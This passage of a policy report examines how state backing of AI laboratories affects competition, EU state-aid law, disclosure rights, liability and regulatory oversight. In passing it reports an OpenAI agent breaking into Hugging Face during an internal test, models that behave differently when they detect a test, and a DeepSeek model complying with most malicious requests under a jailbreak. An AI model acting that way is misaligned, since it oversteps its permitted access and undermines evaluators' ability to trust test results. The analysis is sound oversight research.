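According to CNAS, 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. The figure is based on a June 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI, so it is 18 months old in a fast-growing industry. It also groups machines by location rather than by who runs them, so it can't show whether one laboratory is shutting others out. For example, a processor in Texas that Microsoft owns and OpenAI uses would be counted only as American.

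### Sovereignty as a product

American companies now sell foreign governments AI products and services marketed as supporting sovereignty. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer. The Stanford researchers relied mainly on company announcements and included only projects explicitly labelled as sovereignty projects.

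Nvidia sells the "AI factory", a complete data centre design with chips, networking and software. The survey found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported one. A local operator, often a telephone company, keeps the data in the country and under national law. The buyer controls the building, but switching to AMD's chips later could mean rewriting a lot of software.

These sales also affect competition among chipmakers. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that sovereign AI brings Nvidia roughly $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. Nvidia's largest customers, the American cloud companies, are designing their own chips to replace some of Nvidia's. Governments that want to rely less on American technology are therefore reducing the dependence of its strongest supplier, Nvidia, on the cloud companies.

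Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell cloud services with varying degrees of separation from their ordinary clouds. In the least separated, the American company runs everything and the customer keeps the encryption keys. Some have a local operator, such as S3NS in France, which Thales controls and which uses Google's technology. The most isolated have no connection to the supplier's global network. More separation makes it harder for an American court or official to reach the data, but the customer still needs the supplier for new versions and replacement parts.

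OpenAI had 18 national initiatives by June 2026. About half involved its Stargate data centres, and six covered only education. It adapts its models to local needs but does not let governments inspect or retrain the underlying systems. It can also change its plans, as it did when it shelved Stargate UK.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these packages often rearrange dependence instead of removing it. Smaller national suppliers also depend on foreign chips, clouds or models. The researchers advise governments to accept some dependence and widen their choices, especially with open-source models. Stanford's institute has received money from four of the five companies, and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google. The criticism of "sovereignty washing" is unfavorable to these donors, but the advice to keep buying some of their products benefits them.

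The survey shows why a new national laboratory may bring less competition than its founders expect. If ten governments each finance a laboratory and all buy the same supplier's AI factory, there are ten more model developers but no more chip suppliers. The survey doesn't measure market shares, so it can't show that the packages have made any market more concentrated.

### Europe's private-investor test

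The European Union has the strictest general law on public support for companies. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits member states from giving selected businesses an advantage that threatens to distort competition and affects trade between members, unless an exception applies. A government must normally notify the Commission of planned aid and wait for approval. If it pays before approval, the Commission can order it to recover the aid with interest.

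A state's purchase of shares isn't aid if a private investor of similar size would have accepted the same terms. The easiest way for the state to prove this is to invest at the same time as private investors and with the same risk, as long as they contribute more than a token amount. In 2007 the Commission accepted Amsterdam's investment in a fibre network for which private investors supplied a third of the equity.

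Suppose private investors value a laboratory at €2 billion before a funding round, and a state fund invests €300 million at a valuation of €3 billion.

State's share: 300 ÷ 3,300 ≈ 9.1 per cent

Value of that share at the private valuation: 9.1 per cent × €2.3 billion ≈ €209 million

The state has paid about €91 million too much, and that excess is the laboratory's advantage in legal terms. The Commission could still approve it as aid, for example for research or for an important project of common European interest. It would have to find, among other things, that the aid led the laboratory to do something it wouldn't have done otherwise.

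A non-profit laboratory may be outside these rules, which apply only to economic activity. Independent research that a public body shares widely does not normally count as economic activity. EFAI's licences, which are still unsettled, therefore matter for competition law as well as openness. If EFAI gave one start-up exclusive rights to a model at a low price, the start-up could be receiving aid.

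### The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund

The Commission announced the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund on 25 November 2026, together with the Quantum Act. The fund would buy large shareholdings in European companies working on AI, quantum computing, cybersecurity and other critical technologies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said "our target scale is now €50 billion" (WAM, 2026). WAM also describes a plan to "earmark" up to that sum, but this overstates the commitment, since TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund* notes that the Commission has allocated no budget. The Commission wants the fund to be operating when the EU's next seven-year budget begins in 2028.

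The European Commission's proposed €50 billion sovereign tech equity fund would use money from the EU, member states and partners such as the European Investment Bank to attract private capital. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the European Innovation Council invests up to €30 million in a company and the new Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million, but that officials say strategic companies need larger sums.

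State-aid law would apply to only part of this money. Funds that the Commission or the Investment Bank awards directly, with no discretion for national governments, are not state resources under Article 107, but contributions from member states probably are. In 2020 the Commission examined a pandemic guarantee fund under the state-aid rules because member states had paid for it, even though the Investment Bank's group ran it. The EU's financial rules also require its investment instruments not to distort competition.

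The Scaleup Europe Fund shows how the new fund could pass the private-investor test. The Commission is to supply €1 billion of the Scaleup Europe Fund's €5 billion target, and private investors the rest. The European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund* lists Allianz and Novo Holdings among the founding investors. The private equity firm EQT makes the investment decisions independently and on market terms, according to the European Commission (2026). With private investors supplying four fifths of the money on equal terms, it would be hard to argue that the companies were receiving a subsidy.

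A public fund with a political mission has more difficulty showing that its investment isn't state aid. If private investors would have accepted the same terms, the public money may have been unnecessary. If they wouldn't, the investment is likely to be aid. The Commission's best answer is that European investors may like a company but be too small to lead its funding round. In that case, a public fund can fill the round at the price private investors are paying. This argument doesn't justify paying more for a laboratory's strategic importance.

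Even €50 billion is modest for a fund with so many technologies to support. The Oxford blueprint projected that a single leading computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion in 2028, so the whole fund would pay for fewer than three. If the managers spread the money widely, they will help many specialised companies but probably won't create a rival to OpenAI. Concentrating it on one laboratory may create one, but the managers would then be choosing Europe's champion themselves.

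### The gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Commission opened a call for seven AI gigafactories, which it aims to have running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). The governments' promises to buy some of the computing could involve state aid.

A government that buys the computing it needs through an open tender at the market price gives the operator no unusual advantage. If it promises to pay for far more hours than it can use, it protects the operator from a loss that a competing data centre would have to bear, and the promise could be state aid. The Commission would then ask whether the operator needed it. An early call for interest in 2025 drew 76 responses with up to €230 billion of potential investment, according to the Financial Times' *EU wants to bridge finance gap for quantum computing,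 says tech chief*. These responses were not commitments, but they suggest that at least some data centres could do without much help.

The government can create a second advantage by passing its GPU-hours on to laboratories. Gifts of up to €300,000 to one company over three years are exempt. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 150,000 hours, less than a sixth of the British fund's maximum. Larger gifts to commercial laboratories would need another exemption or the Commission's approval. Open access at a published price would do more for competition, because laboratories that no ministry had chosen could buy the same hours.

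### Would the funds distort venture capital?

*One fund to scale them all* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, supports the Scaleup Europe Fund but describes a difficult balance in how much political direction it should have. If political aims drive its decisions, the fund becomes a way of handing out subsidies and private investors will avoid it. With too little political direction, it will buy into companies that could have raised the money anyway. The Next Web's *Europe is pouring tens of billions of public money into VC* attributes a stronger warning to the Centre, that a large majority of experts saw a risk of distortion in funds of this size.

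Managers of public funds can distort competition by bidding up share prices, keeping weak companies alive or pushing private funds out of the best deals. Europe is more exposed to this than the United States because public money already makes up a large part of its venture capital. The Next Web reports that the European Investment Fund, part of the European Investment Bank Group, backs about a quarter of all European venture capital.

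Supporters reply that there is too little private money to displace. The Jacques Delors Centre puts late-stage venture investment at $21.3 billion in the EU and about $133 billion in the United States. The European Investment Fund's *European Tech Champions Initiative* (2026) gives €15 billion and €85 billion respectively. The definitions evidently differ, but both sources put Europe at roughly a sixth of the American level. Foreign investors lead 82 per cent of funding rounds for Europe's growing companies, and the Centre argues that those companies often move closer to their investors.

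Past studies support the case for state backing. One found that public venture money in Europe increased total investment, and another that private capital grew over three years in regions where the European Investment Fund had invested. As The Next Web points out, most of these studies were done before funds were as large as they are now.

Both sides have a point about the size of the new fund. If it spent €50 billion evenly over seven years, it would invest about €7.1 billion a year. That is nearly half of the €15 billion that investors now put into Europe's late-stage market annually, so the fund's managers would strongly influence prices. Yet the market would still reach only about €22 billion a year, a quarter of the American figure. The gap in capital is real, but a single large buyer could still distort the prices of the few companies its managers consider strategic. Splitting the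 money among several independent managers, and requiring each to invest beside private funds at the same price, would reduce that risk.

The Next Web reports that 62 per cent of European start-ups name hiring as their biggest difficulty in growing, so money may not be the main obstacle. Companies also face different tax and employment rules in each member state, which a larger investment fund would not change.

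### Competitive neutrality, and the American exception

State-aid law addresses particular advantages, while competitive neutrality is the broader principle that state ownership should give a company no advantage over private rivals. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a non-binding recommendation on it in 2021. Australia has applied the principle since the 1990s. Its larger government businesses must account for the taxes they avoid and the cheaper loans they get, and competitors can complain to an independent office.

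Neutrality would mean charging a state-backed laboratory a market price for public processors and adding a fee for cheap state loans. In the earlier example, the laboratory would pay back the €60 million a year it had saved. That would remove the distortion, but also much of the help a new laboratory needs. A government that wants to create an entrant has to give it some advantage, so it should at least state how large the advantage is and when it ends.

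Competitive neutrality is weakest in the Gulf, where the same officials direct AI policy and chair the companies. But since 2023, the EU has been able to act against foreign subsidies that distort its market. When the Emirati state-controlled telephone company e& bought part of the Czech group PPF's telecoms business in 2024, the European Commission objected to e&'s unlimited state guarantee and approved the purchase after e& agreed to give it up. G42 or HUMAIN could face the same scrutiny if they bought a large European company.

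The United States has no general counterpart to Article 107. Antitrust law applies to the companies that receive support, but the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, could not be sued under it. State governments use tax breaks to compete for factories, and in 2006 the Court dismissed a challenge to an Ohio tax break because the taxpayers who brought it lacked standing. Federal purchasing law does require open competition for most contracts, and a losing bidder can protest.

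These rules leave a large gap for AI. A laboratory that unfairly lost a federal contract could challenge the award, but if the government bought a stake in OpenAI, or helped 33 selected groups sell abroad, a rival would struggle to find a law entitling it to equal treatment. The main constraint on such support is Congress's control of spending, which protects the budget more than it protects competitors.

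### Entrants and leaders

Governments whose countries have no leading laboratory mostly support newcomers. The United States and China have leading laboratories, and their governments mostly deal with companies that are already strong. The table gives the likely effect on competition in models, with other markets noted where they matter more.

| Case | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Neither | It isn't trying to win customers, though others can build on its published work |
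| EFAI | Neither so far | It has no laboratory yet; its start-ups could become entrants |
| British fund | New entrants in specialised markets | Most of the money and computing goes to chips, medicine and defence |
| Sarvam | New entrant worldwide, strengthened leader in India | It has a large share of the subsidised processors and several public contracts |
| South Korea's contest | Several stronger challengers | The state supports rivals and removes those that fall behind |
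| G42 and HUMAIN | New entrants in models, strengthened leaders in Gulf computing | The state supplies capital and favours them at home |
| China's national AI fund | Slightly strengthened leaders | It buys small stakes in several established competitors |
| American export help and supercomputers | Strengthened leaders | Large suppliers are best placed to join the selected groups |
| Single American project | Strengthened leader, close to a monopoly | It would absorb or close the other laboratories |

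State support can both help and hurt competition in the same country, as Sarvam's case shows, so one label per country is too simple. India gained a developer that might not otherwise have reached this size, which gives Indian customers one more alternative to American models. But a second Indian start-up now has to compete with a company that got 4,096 subsidised processors and works with the national identity system. Whether India's support has increased competition will depend on whether that second start-up can get processors on similar terms.

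## What state backing does to oversight

State backing affects which AI laws apply to a laboratory, what outsiders can find out about it, where injured people can sue, and how readily officials enforce the rules. The public can usually demand more information from a public laboratory than from a commercial one, but authorities are less likely to punish the public one. A ministry that has given a company processors, contracts and perhaps equity investment may later have to decide whether that company's next model is too dangerous to release.

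### Which AI laws leave out the state

The EU's AI Act covers public laboratories as well as private ones, because its definition of a provider includes public authorities. Its exclusions depend on what the AI is for. Article 2 leaves out systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a private contractor or an army laboratory builds them. If the same system also serves a hospital, the Act applies to the civilian use. The military exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so a developer that sells one model to both a defence ministry and the public still has duties under the Act for that model.

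The research exclusion matters more to a body like EFAI. It covers models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". EFAI could therefore train a model above the systemic-risk threshold and use it only for experiments without having to give the Commission a risk assessment. The exclusion would probably stop applying once companies could download the model. Even then, EFAI might argue that it had not placed the model on the market, because the Act's definition requires commercial activity and a non-profit giving away weights is not engaged in any.

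California's exemption is in its definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to a California Assembly analysis. They probably gave up little by doing so, since a state has limited power over federal operations anyway.

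Congress does have power over federal agencies, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the same exemption. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee.

The bill exempts a kind of risk rather than a kind of laboratory. If the Pentagon lawfully used a commercial model to select targets, the developer would still have to consider whether thieves could steal the weights, but not whether the military's use could kill civilians by mistake. The risk of mistaken killings is close to the danger at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The bill still covers unlawful uses, but the developer would have to conclude that its customer was breaking the law.

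The bill's size thresholds could exempt more of a public laboratory's work. The bill's duties apply only to models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, and the stricter duties also depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
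| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

A public laboratory could spend $30 billion in three years, give its models away and remain in the bill's lowest tier because it had no sales. Its transparency reports would have to cover risk assessments made under its safety framework, but the bill would not require it to have one. A supporter quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the thresholds spare smaller innovators. That is a good reason for the spending test, but not for keeping a laboratory that spends billions in the lowest tier because it has no sales. HUMAIN would be less likely to stay in that tier, because the bill also counts the revenue of companies under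 common control, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund controls many.

A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to third parties. It would not cover a model that a government built for itself. It apparently would not have covered the incident that preceded the bill either, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model.

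### What the public can demand

Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents from public bodies. Whether these laws cover a laboratory depends on its legal form and on how much of it the state owns or finances.

| Country | Bodies covered | Laboratories affected |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | The federal administration, including the two federal institutes of technology | Apertus's developers |
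| United Kingdom | Listed authorities, and companies wholly owned by the public sector | The AI Security Institute, but not start-ups in which the state holds a few shares |
| India | Bodies the government owns, controls or substantially finances | Probably not Sarvam, which has raised far more from private investors |
| United States | Federal agencies and government-controlled corporations | Not a laboratory with a 5 per cent state holding; possibly one under the Sanders draft |

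The UAE has no general freedom of information law. Governments that have one can still exempt bodies they want to shield from requests. In 2022 Britain exempted its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, on the grounds that requests would burden a small organisation.

Where a law does apply, its exemptions for trade secrets and security can cover much of what an outsider would want to know. In 2019 the US Supreme Court made it easier for companies to keep information they give to agencies confidential, ruling that they no longer had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

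AI legislation adds its own exemptions. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internally used models from public-records requests. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would do the same for verifiers' reports held by the Commerce Department, though the developer would have to publish a redacted copy. The federal attorney general or the attorney general of a participating state could ask the department to review a redaction that looked too broad, but a journalist could not.

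Public auditors can see more than the public can. Britain's National Audit Office, for example, can demand documents from a department and report on them to Parliament. But auditors usually check whether the state got value for its money, so they may confirm that a laboratory paid for safety tests without judging whether the tests were any good. They often cannot audit companies in which the state holds only a small stake. India's national auditor audits companies in which governments hold at least 51 per cent, so a 1 or 2 per cent stake in Sarvam would not be enough for it to audit the company.

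### One request, three laboratories

Suppose a journalist wants to know how a new model performed in tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

If the developer is ETH Zurich, the journalist can request the results under Swiss law, and the university normally has 20 days to answer. It may withhold a partner's business secrets or details whose release would endanger security. It might be able to withhold the test questions on these grounds, but it would struggle to justify hiding an overall score. If it refuses, the journalist can ask the federal information commissioner to mediate, and can then go to court.

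Anthropic, a listed company, does not have to answer the journalist, but SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases the model. If it redacts the score as a trade secret, the journalist has no right to appeal. Buying a share would help only slightly. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain records, but a 2025 amendment mostly limited this right to formal documents such as board minutes, which rarely contain raw test results.

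A records request about a classified model at a nuclear weapons laboratory would probably produce nothing. The Energy Department can withhold classified records and can refuse to confirm that they exist. Members of Congress and inspectors with clearance may see the results but can't publish them. The FRONTIER Act would change little, because a developer that deployed a model under security-related confidentiality could postpone its public report as long as it sent the report to the Commerce Department.

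The journalist would have the strongest legal right to an answer from the university, but might get one sooner from Anthropic, which has to publish some information even if nobody requests it. Even complete results might mislead, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts recent frontier models that can do this with a criminal-sentencing tool, whose maker's secrecy a court could end by ordering disclosure. For the frontier models, outsiders need enough access to run their own tests.

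### Suing a laboratory that a state owns

Courts generally refuse to hear cases against foreign states, and this immunity can extend to companies those states own. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a company can claim immunity if a foreign state directly owns most of its shares. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that ownership through another company does not count. HUMAIN belongs to the Public Investment Fund, so it may not qualify through ownership, although it could still argue that it is an organ of the Saudi state. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has a stronger claim because it belongs directly to a government council.

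A state body that is normally immune from lawsuits can still be sued over commercial activity that is sufficiently connected to the United States. Judges decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at what the body did, regardless of its motive. In 1992 the Supreme Court treated Argentina's issuing of government bonds as commercial because private companies also issue bonds. A state laboratory that sells model access to a Texas hospital is likewise engaged in commercial activity, even if its purpose is national prestige.

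Releasing weights for free makes the immunity question harder. If someone in Texas used a Falcon model to cause serious damage, the victims could argue that the release was commercial, since private companies such as Meta release weights too, and that the harm was a direct effect of it. The institute could reply that giving something away is not trade, and that the user caused the harm. A separate exception to immunity covers wrongful injury inside the United States, but not claims about an official's discretionary choices, which might include deciding how much testing a model needs.

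Britain's State Immunity Act gives separate state entities immunity only when they exercise sovereign authority. Private companies also release chatbots, so releasing one is unlikely to qualify. Victims who win in court may still not be paid, because they must then find property of the laboratory that a court can seize.

Like immunity, open-source release can be an obstacle to liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably does not cover Apertus. A company that built Apertus into a paid product could still be liable.

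The FRONTIER Act would also limit the liability of the verifiers who assess the largest developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This could persuade cautious firms to take on the work, but it would remove much of the financial penalty for doing it badly. A verifier could still lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected.

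### Why an owner may hesitate to enforce the rules

Kalash warns that a state with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or challenge its conduct towards competitors. One reason is financial, as in the earlier example where the government's shares lost value when an OpenAI model was delayed. The state may also be reluctant because it depends on the company for public services or has promised voters that the company would succeed.

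Fines work poorly as well. If the state owns a fraction s of a laboratory and imposes a fine F, the private owners bear only

private loss = F × (1 − s)

In February 2013 Britain's financial regulator fined the Royal Bank of Scotland £87.5 million for misconduct over benchmark interest rates. The government owned about four fifths of the bank at the time, so private shareholders bore only about £17.5 million of the fine. The rest in effect moved from one public account to another. If a laboratory were wholly state-owned, the same would be true of the entire fine, although it could still embarrass the managers.

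Evidence from older industries suggests that state backing can weaken oversight. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities, including power plants and water utilities, under American environmental laws. The public facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. AI laboratories differ from these facilities in many ways, but a regulator that fines a public body still risks a dispute with other officials and may leave taxpayers to pay the fine.

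The European Commission could face a conflict of interest over EFAI, because it both supports the project and enforces the AI Act. EFAI has no models yet, and nothing suggests that the Commission would treat it leniently, but in any investigation, enforcement staff would be examining a project their own institution had promoted.

A state can also stop a lab more easily when it owns the lab. The Commerce Department needed a disputed reading of export law to stop Anthropic, whereas the Saudi crown prince could tell HUMAIN to withhold a model. Effective oversight also depends on whether anything obliges him to do so. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, with consequences for them if they fail to act. An owner who can stop a release but answers to nobody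 for allowing it does not meet that standard.

We would ask each laboratory to name the person responsible for a decision, give a date and a measurable figure, and show that someone has used or tested its power to stop a model. G42 names its governance board in its published framework, but its public pages don't describe any occasion when the board stopped a model.

### Separating the owner from the regulator

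The OECD's non-binding guidelines on state-owned enterprises, last revised in 2024, recommend that governments separate ownership from regulation, preferably by giving the shares to a central ownership body. Norway broadly follows this approach in oil, where a separate agency supervises safety at Equinor, which is two-thirds state-owned.

In September 2017 France's independent nuclear safety authority ordered the temporary shutdown of all four reactors at Tricastin because an earthquake might breach a nearby canal embankment. The state owned more than four fifths of EDF, the plant's operator. The case shows that a regulator with its own powers and experts can stop a state-owned company, even in an industry the government considers vital.

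Neither Gulf state discussed here has separated investment in AI from oversight of it. Britain keeps its investment fund apart from the AI Security Institute, but the institute can't order a company to hold back a model.

Kalash proposes placing any state shares in a ring-fenced fund, outside the ministries that regulate AI companies or buy from them. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors would be independent and concerned only with financial returns. He also proposes holding copies of safety documents in escrow so that officials could obtain them if the company collapsed.

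Governments have tried parts of this plan. Britain held its Royal Bank of Scotland shares through a separate company, and the regulator still fined the bank. Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund, which votes its shares but may not hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in a listed company. No government has applied Kalash's full plan to a frontier laboratory. Even if one did, the state's financial interest would remain, so regulators would need protection from the treasury as well as from the fund.

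The FRONTIER Act would make American intervention more orderly. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and Congress would get a copy within three days. The secretary would have to publish final orders, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes this process as the only way any federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

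The procedure guards against hasty or vindictive orders, like the one some feared in June. But a government that owns part of a lab is more likely to do nothing than to issue such an order, and the bill does not require the secretary to explain a decision not to act. The closest thing to a remedy is the requirement that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, which at least creates a record that the secretary knew of it.

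If the federal government buys shares in the laboratories through a fund, state regulators could be a better safeguard because their governments would own none of those shares. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. In November Trahan published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, but the full text had not appeared when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on it.

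### Evaluators who can publish

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees' access, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders can still only ask questions, warn or publish at most laboratories. The right to publish would be especially useful at a state-owned laboratory, because a private warning might reach only the officials who own the laboratory.

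The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would get extensive access, but not this right. They would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, and the developer would publish the redacted version. If the government were a major shareholder in the developer, both recipients would have a reason to play down bad results.

The United States already has stronger oversight of its nuclear weapons sites. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose inspectors examine facilities owned by the Energy Department. The board publishes its recommendations and the energy secretary must respond publicly, but the board can't order a shutdown. A similar body for government AI could let cleared experts read secret test results and publish an unclassified conclusion, so that oversight wouldn't rely on the laboratory to describe its own failures.

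### Does public ownership make laboratories safer?

Supporters of public laboratories argue that these laboratories can spend more time on safety because they have no investors to satisfy. The table compares practices at some of the laboratories discussed so far. It relies on METR's December 2025 list for company frameworks and on the developers' own publications for the rest. EFAI is absent because it has not built a model.

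| Laboratory | Main owner or backer | Safety framework | Safety tests for named models | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private and stock-market investors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private investors and a foundation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | No | Yes | Through open weights |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi | No | Unclear | Through open weights |
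| G42 | Abu Dhabi fund and private investors | Yes | No known example | Annual reviews promised |
| HUMAIN | Saudi state fund | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Founder; state investors since 2026 | No | Some | Through open weights |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese public bodies | Yes | Yes, including other developers' models | Worked with Concordia AI |
| Naver Cloud | Private; public support until January 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

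A laboratory marked "unclear" may still run tests. Tran (2026) cautions in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on AI sovereignty, that missing evidence leaves an institution's capacity unresolved. A "yes" also calls for caution, because a published framework proves that a company has rules but not that it follows them.

On this evidence, the leading commercial laboratories do more than most state-backed ones. The December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found a similar gap among companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and Meta each received a D. The low grades were not limited to state-backed companies, since Zhipu had city governments among its investors but Meta and DeepSeek then had no comparable backing. The index did not grade any state-founded laboratory.

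Distance from the frontier could explain the gap equally well. A laboratory with a weak model has less reason to test for dangerous capabilities, and the state-backed laboratories are mostly behind. Let S be a laboratory's score for safety practice, P be 1 if the state backs it and 0 otherwise, and D be its distance behind the frontier in years:

S = a + bP + cD

Here b is the effect of state backing and c is the effect of each year behind the frontier. Suppose the commercial laboratories are at the frontier and score 3, while the state-backed ones are a year behind and score 1. The data then show only that b + c = −2. Either state backing or distance could account for the whole difference, or state backing could even raise the score by 1 while distance lowers it by 3. Adding more laboratories of the same two kinds would not separate the effects. Rost has a similar problem with six oversight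 arrangements, because the ones that deal with the most capable AI may also be the least well designed.

Some cases don't fit the pattern, and they suggest that distance matters. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The centre has an interest in making American models look good. State ownership can't explain the result, because DeepSeek had no state shareholder at the time.

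Abu Dhabi's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute are both state-backed and both trail the frontier, but only G42 has published a framework. G42 depends on Microsoft's investment and American export licences, which gives it more reason to reassure outsiders. American law is a further complication, because California requires large developers to publish a framework regardless of who owns them.

A state-owned frontier laboratory would be the most informative case, but none exists. The next best evidence would come from following one laboratory before and after the state bought a substantial share. DeepSeek is a possible starting point, but the state's shares in it carry so few votes that any change in its safety practice would be hard to attribute to them.
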